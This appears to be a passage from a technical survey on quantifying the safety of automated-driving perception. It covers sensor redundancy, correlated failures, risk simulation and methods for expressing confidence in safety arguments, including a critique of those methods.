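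With the coarse estimates now available, the choice may hardly matter. The lowest bound in the traffic-sign test was 0.72%, so a car with a threshold of 0.5% would have fallen back every time. Raising the threshold alone would mean accepting more errors. It would be better to first reduce the harm an error can cause, for instance with a second sensor, so that the threshold can rise without adding risk.

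An estimate that hovers around the threshold can also make the car switch repeatedly between fallback and normal driving, especially with a decision tree whose output jumps at its boundaries. The car might brake, speed up and brake again as a pedestrian's measured distance wavers around 15 metres. Engineers can prevent this by requiring the uncertainty to stay well below the threshold for a few seconds before the car returns to normal driving. But each fallback then lasts longer, and a car that stays slow while the traffic around it speeds up is more likely to be hit from behind.

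## From component errors to harm

To estimate an injury rate from a component's error rate, engineers need a model of how the design combines its components and which errors tend to happen together.

### Fault trees and voting

Engineers start a fault tree from the event they want to prevent, such as the car not braking for a partly blocked lane. Below it they draw the failures that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the failures beneath it have to happen, and an OR gate means that one is enough. For two independent failures with probabilities a and b:

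AND: a × b

OR: a + b − a × b

In a fault tree, perception failure and brake failure belong under an OR gate, because the car hits the other vehicle if either occurs. Extra sensors can make up for each other's failures, since several have to fail before the car overlooks the other vehicle, but they cannot make up for unreliable brakes.

In the BMW example, the radar, lidar and camera channels each track obstacles and check the safety distance, and the car brakes if at least two of them request it. It fails to brake if at least two channels miss the obstacle. If the three miss probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃ and the channels fail independently, the probability of this is:

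p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

The last term is there because each of the first three includes the case in which all the channels fail. After 0, 1 and 2 misses in 1,000 encounters, the Bayesian estimates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, which gives p = 1.1×10⁻⁵. (A later passage of the paper prints the three estimates ten times too small.)

The voting rule is a compromise between missing obstacles and braking unnecessarily. The table compares it with two alternatives, assuming each sensor also has a 1 in 1,000 chance (an invented figure) of reporting an obstacle on an empty stretch of road.

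| The car brakes if | Probability of missing an obstacle | Probability of needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| At least one sensor detects something | 6×10⁻⁹ | 3×10⁻³ |
| At least two sensors do | 1.1×10⁻⁵ | 3×10⁻⁶ |
| All three sensors do | 6×10⁻³ | 1×10⁻⁹ |

Redundancy also reduces the test data needed. If engineers tested the whole car and counted only its failures to brake, they would need about 91,000 encounters without a failure to reach an estimate of 1.1×10⁻⁵. Werling and colleagues round this to 100,000, or 100 times the 1,000 encounters they used. The estimate is still 22 times the blocked lane's limit of 5×10⁻⁷. Testing the whole car would take 2 million encounters without a failure to meet that limit, whereas counting each sensor's misses would have taken about 2,450 if none of the sensors had missed anything.

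### When sensors fail together

These savings depend on the sensors failing independently. Suppose each sensor misses the obstacle with probability 2×10⁻³, and 5% of these misses have a cause that affects all three sensors. The probability of a shared miss is then 10⁻⁴, about nine times the result for independent sensors and 200 times the limit. To keep shared misses within the limit, engineers would have to reduce them to one in 4,000 of each sensor's misses.

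A test of 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal the problem, because it would have a 90% chance of containing no shared miss. Reliability engineers call this way of splitting off a shared fraction the beta-factor model. Werling and colleagues mention it, but note that such a fraction is hard to estimate from rare failures.

Separate counts for each sensor can also hide a shared failure. In the BMW example, one sensor missed the obstacle once and another missed it twice. If both sensors missed it in the same trial, the car would have failed to brake once in 1,000 trials. A direct estimate would then be 2/1002, about 180 times the calculated value. Engineers should record which sensors failed together, not just how often each one failed.

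Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving*, describe dependence with a correlation coefficient ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always coincide. If two channels have the same small error probability p, the probability that both fail is:

joint failure probability ≈ ρ × p + p²

If two channels each have an error probability of 2×10⁻³, a correlation of only 0.01 between their errors raises the probability that both err together from 4×10⁻⁶ to 2.4×10⁻⁵. The effect on testing is larger. In the most favourable case considered, directly testing whether perception is safer than a human driver would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent channels would reduce this to about 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 would raise that to 37 billion.

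Proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system. If the limit for the system is p_limit, Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that 95% confidence requires about 2.7 ÷ p_limit trials, even if the true correlation is zero. For the blocked lane, that is 5.4 million encounters, compared with 6 million for the direct test.

In the same study, the errors of two small neural networks that read handwritten letters had a correlation of 0.71 when the networks learned from the same images and 0.58 when they learned from different ones. Giving them different architectures made almost no difference. Their errors coincided most closely on the images where both were confident, so confidence scores would not have revealed these shared errors. Wrong labels are one possible reason, because they would make two correct answers look like a shared error.

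Gottschalk and colleagues warn that these results do not apply directly to sensors as different as cameras, lidar and radar. When they gave five networks different views of three-dimensional digits, the average correlation fell to about 0.25. This supports using different sensors, but 0.25 is still far too high to justify multiplying the error probabilities.

BMW's three channels are likely to share fewer failures because they use different physical principles and their networks learn from separate data sets, but these differences don't give a value for ρ. The channels also share some inputs, including the estimate of where the lane is. Werling and colleagues omit errors in that estimate from their example for simplicity. If the estimate placed the blocking vehicle outside the car's lane, none of the channels would request braking, even if all three detected the vehicle.

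A car with three kinds of sensor may have less redundancy if it merges their data early. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that sensors feeding a single channel may cover the same area without being independent. In tests for *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), networks that merged camera and radar data still relied heavily on the camera, and disturbing the camera image substantially worsened their detections. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes faults that occur before the data is merged, such as a frozen image or a wrong calibration. A calibration fault can shift the measured positions of objects while each sensor appears to work normally.

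### When the channels share an unknown error rate

Suppose a car has two identical detectors with the same unknown miss rate p, and that they would fail independently if p were known. After 1,000 trials without a miss, the average estimate of p is 1/1002. Squaring it gives 1.0×10⁻⁶, but this is too low for the probability that both detectors miss the same obstacle. The correct calculation averages p² over all the values that p might have:

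average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p

For this record, the average of p² is 2 ÷ (1002 × 1003), or 2.0×10⁻⁶. This is twice the square of the average p, because if p is higher than expected, it is higher for both detectors. With three identical detectors, the probability that all of them fail is six times the cube of the average p.

In the BMW example, each sensor has its own miss rate and its own record, so multiplying the averages is reasonable when the only uncertainty comes from those records. But doubts about the test itself affect all three sensors. If there is a 10% chance that every sensor misses obstacles ten times as often in real traffic as on the test track, each sensor's average miss rate is 1.9 times as high. Multiplying the new averages raises the combined miss probability by a factor of 3.6, to 4×10⁻⁵. The correct factor is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, which gives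 1.2×10⁻⁴.

### Common causes such as rain

Some causes affect different parts of the car. Rain shortens the range at which sensors detect obstacles, and it makes the road slippery, so the car needs more room to stop. In an invented example, it rains 10% of the time and only rain lengthens the braking distance. The sensors detect obstacles late in 1% of dry encounters and 10% of wet ones, and the car crashes if late detection coincides with a long braking distance. The true probability of a crash is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. An engineer who treats late detection and long braking distance as independent multiplies their overall rates, 1.9% and 10%, and gets 0.19%, less than a fifth of the true figure.

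Werling and colleagues give other examples. Radar and lidar can both have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from the background. Trucks can be harder to track than cars, and a collision with one may also cause different injuries. On a slippery road, a car that has lost control of its steering may be unable to carry out the emergency stop meant to make this failure safe.

A fault tree handles these cases badly because it may have trouble with common causes and it treats each component as either working or failed. Engineers can convert the tree into a Bayesian network, the diagram of causes and effects described earlier, and add a box for rain with arrows to both detection distance and braking distance. They then estimate each distance separately, using data from wet and dry roads, so they don't need a single data set that covers every combination of conditions.

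This works only for causes that engineers have identified. To find them, Werling and colleagues use designed experiments, which they illustrate with artificial data. They consider four factors that might affect a sensor's detection distance: the other vehicle's sideways offset, its angle, the car's own speed and rain. Changing one factor at a time in 100 trials reveals the effects of offset and speed. Testing all 16 combinations in 96 trials also reveals the effect of the angle. The first design does not reveal it because the angle matters only at high speed in this data, and those trials changed the angle only at low speed.

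### Simulating the blocked lane

For the blocked lane, Werling and colleagues combine everything in a stochastic simulation, which means playing through a large number of randomly generated encounters. Each one has four steps:

1. The software draws the type, position and angle of the blocking vehicle and the speed of the automated car, mostly from distributions fitted to fleet data.
2. It draws the distance at which each sensor detects the vehicle.
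3. It works out when at least two sensors have requested braking, and subtracts the distance the car covers before the brakes act.
4. It calculates the speed of any collision, and from this and the masses of the two vehicles the probability of injury.

If the car travels at speed v and brakes at a constant deceleration a, starting at distance d from the obstacle, the collision speed is:

collision speed = √(v² − 2 × a × d)

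A car braking at a constant rate a from speed v stops within distance d if v² is no greater than 2 × a × d. Suppose it is travelling at 60 km/h and brakes at 7 m/s², the value in the BMW example, and its sensors detect the blocking vehicle at 40, 25 and 12 metres. If the brakes act half a second after the second detection, the car travels 8.3 of the remaining 25 metres before it starts to slow, and hits the vehicle at 24 km/h. Counting the late detection as a failure in a fault tree would mean assuming a collision at 60 km/h.

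Werling and colleagues simulate 100,000 encounters and get a probability of severe or worse injury of 5.6×10⁻⁵ per encounter. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is 1.12×10⁻⁶ such injuries per hour. Without a safety factor, the limit for all causes in their example is the human rate of 1.5×10⁻⁷ per hour, which this one scenario exceeds more than sevenfold.

Most of this risk must come from late detections. If the two sensors' complete misses are independent, both sensors miss the vehicle with a probability of 1.1×10⁻⁵. Even if every such encounter caused a severe injury, complete misses would account for only a fifth of the risk, so a team that counted only them would underestimate it at least fivefold.

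### What the error margin leaves out

The simulation result's 95% interval, 5.6×10⁻⁵ ± 1.1×10⁻⁵, covers only the random variation from simulating a limited number of encounters. Simulating 10 million encounters instead of 100,000 would make the margin ten times smaller without adding any information about the car or the roads.

The interval does not account for uncertainty in the inputs, such as how often the car meets a blocked lane, how conditions vary and how severe the injuries are. If the car could meet a blocked lane anywhere from once every 100 hours to once every 25 hours, the injury rate could be anywhere from 5.6×10⁻⁷ to 2.2×10⁻⁶ per hour, a much wider range than the simulation's interval.

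Engineers can include this uncertainty by running the simulation many times and drawing a new set of plausible inputs for each run. The spread of the results then reflects their uncertainty about the inputs they vary, but not mistakes in the model, such as a missing common cause of failures.

Rare events can make even the sampling margin unreliable. If the probability that two sensors both miss the vehicle completely is 1.1×10⁻⁵ per encounter, 100,000 simulated encounters would include about one such miss on average, and there is a 33% chance that they would include none. Werling and colleagues recommend special sampling methods when each simulated encounter takes a lot of computing. In importance sampling, for example, the software might generate sensor failures at 100 times their actual rate and count each one as a hundredth of a failure.

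### Finding the cause of the risk

Werling and colleagues then run a global sensitivity analysis, varying all the inputs over their full ranges to find which ones account for the high-risk encounters. In the blocked lane, the main input is the car's own speed. At higher speeds, all three sensors detect the vehicle later, the braking distance is longer and the collision is more severe. More accurate brake control would barely reduce the risk.

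In the fleet data, vehicles block the lane because traffic in the next lane is congested, so the developers limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it. The two obvious alternatives have serious drawbacks. Removing the filter that ignores very brief sensor readings would eliminate much of the delay in detection, but it would also cause more needless braking. Lowering the system's maximum speed would make the system unavailable too much of the time.

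Werling and colleagues choose the speed limit with a local sensitivity analysis, which means changing one setting slightly and recalculating the risk. They aim to bring the risk within the total budget without making the system less available, but they do not give an injury rate for the changed design. The change is well chosen because speed is a common cause of error in all three sensors. Going slower gives them all more time, whereas improving one would leave the other two with the same weakness.

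### Why consecutive errors matter more

A car's tracking software remembers objects for a short time, so the danger comes from a long run of missed detections. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) analyze this danger for a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. The lidar detector processes ten frames per second, and the tracker forgets the vehicle after nine consecutive misses. In the worst case, another five frames without braking then make a collision unavoidable. A hazardous approach therefore contains at least 14 misses in at most 55 frames.

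If misses in different frames are independent, the probability of a hazardous approach is:

sum from i = 14 to 55 of [C(55, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ⁱ]

Here p is the probability of a miss in one frame, and C(55, i) is the number of ways to choose which i frames contain the misses. Small changes in p have a very large effect:

| Surroundings | Misses in test frames | Upper bound per frame | Upper bound per approach |
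|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.2% of 1,479 | 6.7% | 1.15×10⁻⁵ |
| Crowded | 4.5% of 67 | 11.0% | 2.06×10⁻³ |

The detector missed slightly fewer vehicles in crowded scenes, but the upper bound is much higher because there were only 67 crowded frames, with three misses among them. Although at most 4.3% of approaches are crowded, they account for almost 90% of the combined bound of 10⁻⁴, so the obvious next step is to collect more crowded scenes. Salay and colleagues use a normal approximation, which is unreliable with three misses. An exact calculation raises the bound for crowded scenes to about 15% per frame and 3.6% per approach.

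Their result would not be good enough for a real car. They assume one approach every 500 metres, or 80 per hour at 40 km/h, so the bound of 10⁻⁴ allows one hazardous approach in about 125 hours. Several of their assumptions are deliberately cautious, including that 14 misses always lead to a crash, and they present the case as a demonstration of the method.

Independence between frames is the weakest assumption, as Salay and colleagues acknowledge. If the detector misses an unusual car in one frame, it will probably miss it in the following frames too. Suppose one stopped car in 10,000 is of a kind that the detector never recognises. This adds 10⁻⁴ to the probability of a hazardous approach, nearly nine times the bound for ordinary surroundings. Yet it raises the miss rate per frame only from 5.20% to 5.21%, too small a change for any realistic test to detect.

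*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. The number of collisions depended much more on the longest period without a detection than on the overall detection rate. The car could avoid a collision even when its detector often missed the vehicle ahead, as long as each gap in detection was short enough.

In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds in simulated motorway driving, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The crashes happened after the vehicle had reappeared. The control software treated it as a new object, which delayed braking by an average of 0.6 seconds. Keeping lost objects in memory for longer would help, but it would also make the car react for longer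 to objects that were never there.

Engineers should therefore report how long misses last as well as how often they occur. This requires testing on continuous recordings, because engineers cannot measure runs of errors from separate images.

### Weighting errors by their effect

The position of a missed object matters as much as how long the detector misses it. Suppose a car travelling at 60 km/h loses half a second because of a missed detection. If the obstacle was 60 metres away, the braking needed to stop in time rises from 2.3 to 2.7 m/s², which is still gentle. If it was 25 metres away, the required braking rises from 5.6 to 8.3 m/s², more than the 7 m/s² at which the car in the BMW example brakes.

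*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) rates missed and false detections by how hard the car would have to brake or steer. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) combines an object's speed, direction, distance, size and the damage a collision could cause into one score. *EPSM* (2025) adds errors in lane detection, and on a data set of simulated accidents it identified dangerous errors that ordinary accuracy measures missed.

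The direction of an error also matters. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) puts speed and distance errors in the same group as missed objects if the errors make a dangerous situation look safe, because the car may then fail to brake. It groups the opposite errors with false detections, because they may cause needless braking. The two groups belong to different parts of the risk budget, so a single average error in metres that combines them is of little use.

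A car can allow for the more dangerous direction of error while it is driving. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) describes a method that estimates a range of positions consistent with the camera's output and has the car act as if the most dangerous one were true. In simulated cruise control, this prevented a safety violation in 33 of 45 scenarios where the original system had failed, and the corrected drives took only 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues suggest that the other 12 scenarios may have failed because the true position lay outside the estimated range.

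Developers can also account for the effects of errors when they train a component. Corso, Katz and colleagues (*Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, 2022) built a camera system that helps an aircraft detect and avoid other aircraft. They calculated how much each kind of perception error would increase the risk of a collision, penalised the dangerous errors more heavily during training, and generated extra training data for the situations where errors mattered most. The collision risk was 37% lower than with a system trained in the usual way.

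A weighted score is useful for comparing two detectors, but it is not a probability. Salay and colleagues' method counts only the errors that could contribute to a crash and calculates the probability that enough of them occur in one approach to make it hazardous. The limits of both methods depend on the rest of the car. If developers shorten the tracker's memory from nine frames to five without changing the detector, an approach becomes hazardous with ten misses instead of 14. At the same bound of 6.7% per frame, the probability of a hazardous approach rises from about 1 in 90,000 to about 1 in 300.

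## Representing doubt about the safety argument itself

A failure probability is a claim about the car, such as that it fails to brake in at most one of two million encounters with a partly blocked lane. Confidence is how sure people are, given their evidence, that such a claim is true. A team can calculate a tiny failure probability and still seriously doubt the calculation, because the labels may be wrong or the tests may leave out the most dangerous encounters. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) therefore describe a dependability case as reasoning that supports a claim "at a particular level of confidence".

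Confidence in this sense is a probability that people assign to a claim. It differs from the confidence level of a statistical test, which accounts only for random variation in the sample. A 99% upper bound calculated from badly labelled test data may warrant much less than 99% confidence.

### Why 99% confidence may not be enough

Suppose a team is 99% confident that the car meets its limit of 5×10⁻⁷. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula for what the remaining doubt adds to the risk:

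overall risk = P × risk if the argument is correct + (1 − P) × risk if it is not

P is the confidence in the argument. If the team knows nothing about how the car behaves when the argument is wrong, it has to allow for a car that never brakes:

0.99 × 5×10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

The only safe bound on the failure probability is therefore about 1%, which is 20,000 times the limit. If a blocked lane occurs every 50 hours and one in ten collisions is fatal, this bound would allow 2×10⁻⁵ deaths per hour, or 2,000 times the human rate in the BMW example. Strengthening the claim to 5×10⁻⁹ would hardly help, because nearly all of the 1% comes from doubt about the argument.

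Safety assessments are sometimes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*. Still, nobody expects a tested car to fail every time it needs to brake, and the team can lower the bound on risk by including the reasons for this in the safety case. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues study how to reason cautiously from a claim and a stated confidence in it in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*.

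One way to lower the bound is to add a weaker claim that the team can hold with more confidence. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, calls this a "backup" argument. If basic tests leave practically no doubt that the car fails in at most one encounter out of 1,000, the bound becomes:

0.99 × 5×10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.05×10⁻⁵

This is about a thousand times lower than before, though still 21 times the limit.

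Operating without failure also lowers the bound. Conservative Bayesian inference gives a worst-case failure probability for the next encounter of about 4.2×10⁻⁶ after 1,000 new encounters without a failure, and about 10⁻⁶ after 7,400. The bound falls because a car that failed often would probably have failed already. But the calculation is valid only if the team was right to be 99% confident at the start and did not use the same encounters to reach that confidence. Experience also comes too late for people who meet the car in its first weeks on the road, whereas a backup argument limits their risk from the first day.

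Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, describe a more favourable case. If engineers are 95% confident that a system has no critical faults, then n hours without a failure make another 10 × n failure-free hours likely. This reasoning suits conventional software, which may contain no critical faults. A learned detector always makes some errors, so its developers must start by believing that its failure rate is low, which is harder to justify.

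### What a claim about a component has to include

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, write a component's safety requirement as a contract. For every input i:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

A(i) means that input i satisfies the assumptions about the operational design domain (ODD) and the rest of the car. M(i) is the network's output, and G is the guarantee that this output must meet. No perception network meets its guarantee every time, so Burton and Herd require the output to meet G for a sufficient share of inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in use.

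A claim about the camera in the traffic-jam car might then look like this:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | The camera channel detects a vehicle that partly blocks the lane |
| Rate and bound | It misses at most 3 in 1,000, the 95% upper bound |
| ODD | Motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, without rain or construction sites |
| Data | No misses in 1,000 test-track encounters, with speeds and positions drawn at random from customer data |
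| Assumptions | The encounters are independent, the labels are correct, the test vehicles resemble those in traffic, and the camera and software have not changed |

Without the last three rows, a reader could take the figure of 3 in 1,000 to cover rain, or a camera that the manufacturer has since replaced.

Developers can measure the failure rate only in their tests. The difference between this rate and the rate in use is part of what Burton and Herd call the assurance gap. The two rates can differ because the mix of conditions in use differs from the mix in the tests. Developers may also have tested a substitute for the guarantee, such as robustness to image noise, and assumed that a robust network will detect enough vehicles.

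### Context, evidence and inference

Burton and Herd look for weak points in an argument by examining doubt about its context, evidence and inferences. For the camera claim, engineers might disagree on when a lane counts as partly blocked (context), the labellers might have overlooked some vehicles (evidence), and detecting a vehicle at some point might not mean detecting it early enough to brake (inference). For each of these three parts, the team should give grounds for its belief, identify the remaining doubts and explain why they are small enough to accept.

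Burton and Herd apply this to a neural network that recognises pedestrians. One doubt is that nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like, so they suggest requiring the network to detect every obstacle, human or not. They find three more doubts about a detector of unfamiliar inputs: engineers cannot say exactly which inputs are unfamiliar (context), such inputs are too rare for thorough tests (evidence), and it is unclear how many of the network's errors they cause (inference).

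Burton and Herd also rank doubts on a scale taken from the economist Sheila Dow. The lowest level is chance itself. The next is statistical error in measuring a probability, followed by doubt about whether the evidence is relevant and complete. The highest is doubt about whether anyone understands what produces the results. A test with ten times as many encounters reduces statistical error but may not reduce the doubts at the two highest levels.

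Burton and Herd conclude that a convincing argument may be possible if engineers have a good understanding of either the task and its environment or the network's behaviour. If engineers understand neither, they consider such an argument inconceivable with the methods of 2023. They recommend starting with a narrow ODD and widening it as evidence accumulates. The traffic-jam car is an example of this approach. Their conclusion is a judgement, because they did not test their framework on a complete safety case.

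### Collecting the evidence in stages

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, present a method called AMLAS. It has six stages, which run alongside the development of the component:

1. Describe the whole system, its environment, the component's role and the hazards to which it could contribute.
2. Translate the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component, and show that they match.
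3. Show that the data for training, validation and testing is suitable for those requirements.
4. Show that the choice of model and training method is suitable.
5. Test the trained model on inputs that were not in its training data.
6. Show that the component still meets the system's safety requirements once it is installed.

Each stage has a template for its part of the safety argument. If testing shows that the component misses vehicles in low sun, for example, the team may have to return to the second stage to tighten the requirements and to the third to collect more data. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous.

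In one of their examples, a car on a motorway correctly recognises a sign that applies only to vehicles taking the exit, but stops on the main carriageway. A test that measured only sign recognition would count this as a success, which shows why the first stage matters.

AMLAS helps a team decide which evidence to collect, but it does not calculate how much confidence the evidence justifies.

### Bayesian networks

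Suppose the camera passes two tests of its limit of 3 misses in 1,000, one on a track and one using recordings from customer cars. The same people labelled the data for both tests. How confident should the team be that the camera meets its limit?

To answer with a Bayesian network, engineers draw arrows from the camera's true quality and the accuracy of the labels to the two test results, then supply the probabilities. In this invented case, they start 80% confident that the camera is good and 90% confident that the labels are accurate. A good camera passes each test 95% of the time. A bad one passes each test 5% of the time if the labels are accurate, but 80% of the time if they are not, because the labellers have overlooked the same vehicles as the camera.

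Confidence in the camera rises from 80% to 96.8% after one pass and to 98.2% after two. If the engineers had forgotten that the tests share their labels, they would have calculated 99.6% and underestimated their doubt by a factor of four.

The main advantage of a Bayesian network is that it can represent such links, but somebody has to find them and estimate every probability. In one invented example, engineers check whether a specification is testable before they begin testing. Bloomfield and Rushby, who devised the example, report that with this check, the chance that a faulty system passes falls from 33% to 13%, but the probabilities printed in their report give about 14% and 8%. The discrepancy shows how hard it is to check even a small network by eye.

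### Belief functions and subjective logic

A single probability cannot show whether a confidence of 50% comes from balanced evidence or from no evidence. In Dempster–Shafer theory, an assessor distinguishes these cases by dividing a total of 1 among evidence for the claim, evidence against it and an uncommitted remainder. "Belief" is the share for the claim, and "plausibility" is 1 minus the share against it.

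Subjective logic, which CUBICS uses to estimate error rates, has the same three quantities, but it usually combines them differently. The table applies one common rule from each theory to invented assessments of the two camera tests:

| | For the claim | Against the claim | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track test | 0.800 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| Replayed recordings | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| Both, by Dempster's rule | 0.910 | 0.039 | 0.051 |
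| Both, by adding evidence in subjective logic | 0.815 | 0.074 | 0.111 |

Dempster's rule multiplies the shares for every pair of judgements, discards the contradictory pairs and scales up the rest. It treats the tests as independent evidence about the same claim, so their agreement strengthens belief. Belief in the claim is then 0.91 and its plausibility is 0.96.

The rule from subjective logic converts each assessment into an equivalent number of observations and adds them up. The track test counts as about 11 observations and the recordings as about 5, and combining all 16 leaves less belief uncommitted. The ratio of favourable to unfavourable evidence is 11 to 1, between the track test's 16 to 1 and the recordings' 6 to 1. Counting observations makes sense for an error rate, where they are real trials. It is harder to interpret for a statement such as "the labels are accurate", because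 nobody has observed 11 sets of labels. Both rules also assume independent sources, so both results are too confident if the tests share bad labels.

Dempster's rule can also hide a contradiction between sources that an engineer would want to explain. If one source puts 0.9 on the claim and another puts 0.9 against it, each leaving 0.1 uncommitted, the combined result is 0.47 for, 0.47 against and only 0.05 uncommitted.

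*Certus* (2025) presents a special-purpose language for assessing confidence in safety arguments. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) explores how to derive the meaning of a whole assessment from its parts. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) presents a way to revise confidence while the system is in use. Better notation makes these calculations easier to repeat and check, but somebody still has to supply the opinions that go into them.

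### Listing reasons the claim might be false

Engineers can also write down their doubts without giving them numbers. A reason to doubt a claim is called a defeater. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish between rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think that the claim is false, and undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for it. For the camera, the list might begin like this:

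| Defeater | Kind | Response |
|---|---|---|
| On a later drive, the camera missed 3 of 50 trailers that blocked the lane | Rebutting | Withdraw the claim until the team has found and fixed the cause |
| The labellers overlooked some vehicles that the camera also missed | Undercutting | Ask a second group to label a random sample |
| Vehicles on the track were easier to detect than those in traffic | Undercutting | Compare detection distances on the track and in customer recordings |
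| Developers adjusted the network after seeing the test results | Undercutting | Repeat the test with new data |

The result is a record of which doubts the team has resolved, which it has accepted and which are still open.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) presents a method of the same name in which defeaters are central. In one example, engineers use random tests to support a claim about a failure probability, and a reviewer asks how they know the assumptions behind the statistics are true. The engineers respond by separating the argument about chance from the argument about their own lack of knowledge, so that a good test result cannot hide a doubtful assumption.

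In Assurance 2.0, assessors first check that each claim follows from the claims and evidence below it, then look for defeaters, and only then calculate confidence. They may accept minor doubts but must count them, because an analysis tool's minor warnings may be tolerable if there are ten but not if there are a hundred.

A list of defeaters contains only what somebody has thought of, so an empty list may mean only that nobody looked thoroughly. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues held two workshops at which outside experts could challenge their templates, which is a good way to find doubts that a development team has missed. Assurance 2.0 also requires an argument so strong that no credible new information would change the assessment. This standard is hard to meet for a learned detector, since a new kind of trailer could change the assessment.

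### The same confidences can give very different answers

If assessors do want a number, they have to decide how the supporting claims relate to each other. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate the confidence in a conclusion from three claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

| Relation between the three claims | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and nobody knows how they are related | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
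| All must be true, and they are independent | Product of the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each depends on the success of the one before | Product of the confidences, given the earlier successes | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk | Average, weighted by risk | 86.5% |
| They support the same conclusion but overlap completely | Highest confidence | 90% |
| They are independent grounds for the same conclusion | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

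The doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%, so the structure of an argument can matter more than its numerical inputs. An assessor who wanted a favourable result could get one by describing overlapping tests as independent.

Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply the result by the confidence in a "side claim", which states the conditions for the reasoning to hold. In their example, testing alone gives engineers 95% confidence in a conclusion, and a separate analysis alone gives them 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. Multiplying this by 90% confidence in the side claim that they are independent and sufficiently different lowers it to about 89.6%.

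The 89.6% is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so adding the analysis appears to have weakened the case. If the side claim is false, the calculation counts neither source as evidence, even though the testing would still provide some. The 89.6% is a valid lower bound, but a team that took it as its best estimate might drop useful evidence.

### Graydon and Holloway's critique

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a 2016 NASA report that also led to a 2017 journal article, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 ways to calculate confidence. They made slight changes to the inventors' published worked examples to see whether the results still made sense. Nine of the techniques gave implausible results. The other three had no published example suitable for this test.

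In one technique based on Dempster–Shafer theory, good evidence could hide bad evidence. Graydon and Holloway considered a system with 21 hazards and changed the evidence for one of them from strongly favourable to strongly unfavourable. The overall safety score fell only from 0.801 to 0.765. When they described 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, the score dropped to 0.079, although the system and the evidence were the same.

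Another technique used a Bayesian network to support the claim that a system was safe because engineers had eliminated its hazards. Reducing confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Someone who doubts the list that much should not be 86.4% confident that the system is safe.

Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that the techniques work in practice. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged the strength of arguments on a five-point scale. Their judgements typically differed from the calculated results by about one point, but a student's two judgements of the same argument differed by almost as much. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but this doesn't show that it does.

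They concluded that, without much stronger evidence for these techniques, nobody should use them to decide whether to put a critical system into service. They proposed checking whether different assessors get similar results, whether different but acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

### Replies to the critique

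Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their method would not let good evidence hide bad evidence, because assessors must reject an argument with an unsupported claim before they calculate anything. This is a reasonable defence of the whole procedure, but it relies on human review to catch a problem that the calculation would not reveal. If 19 equally important claims have 95% confidence and one has 50%, their average is still 92.8%.

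Their method handles the incomplete list of hazards better. It treats the list's completeness as a side claim and multiplies confidence in the other claims by confidence in that one. If confidence in the other claims is 90% and confidence that the list is complete is 85%, overall confidence is 76.5%. If confidence that the list is complete were 0.1%, overall confidence would be 0.09%.

Bloomfield and Rushby regard the objection about dividing hazards as contrived. In Graydon and Holloway's version, two claims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger claim into ten parts, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that each part would have less evidence and so deserve less confidence. That may be true of a divided test campaign, but weighting by risk is a more reliable solution. If the stronger claim covers half of the risk, its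 ten parts together still cover half, and the weighted average stays at 72.5%.

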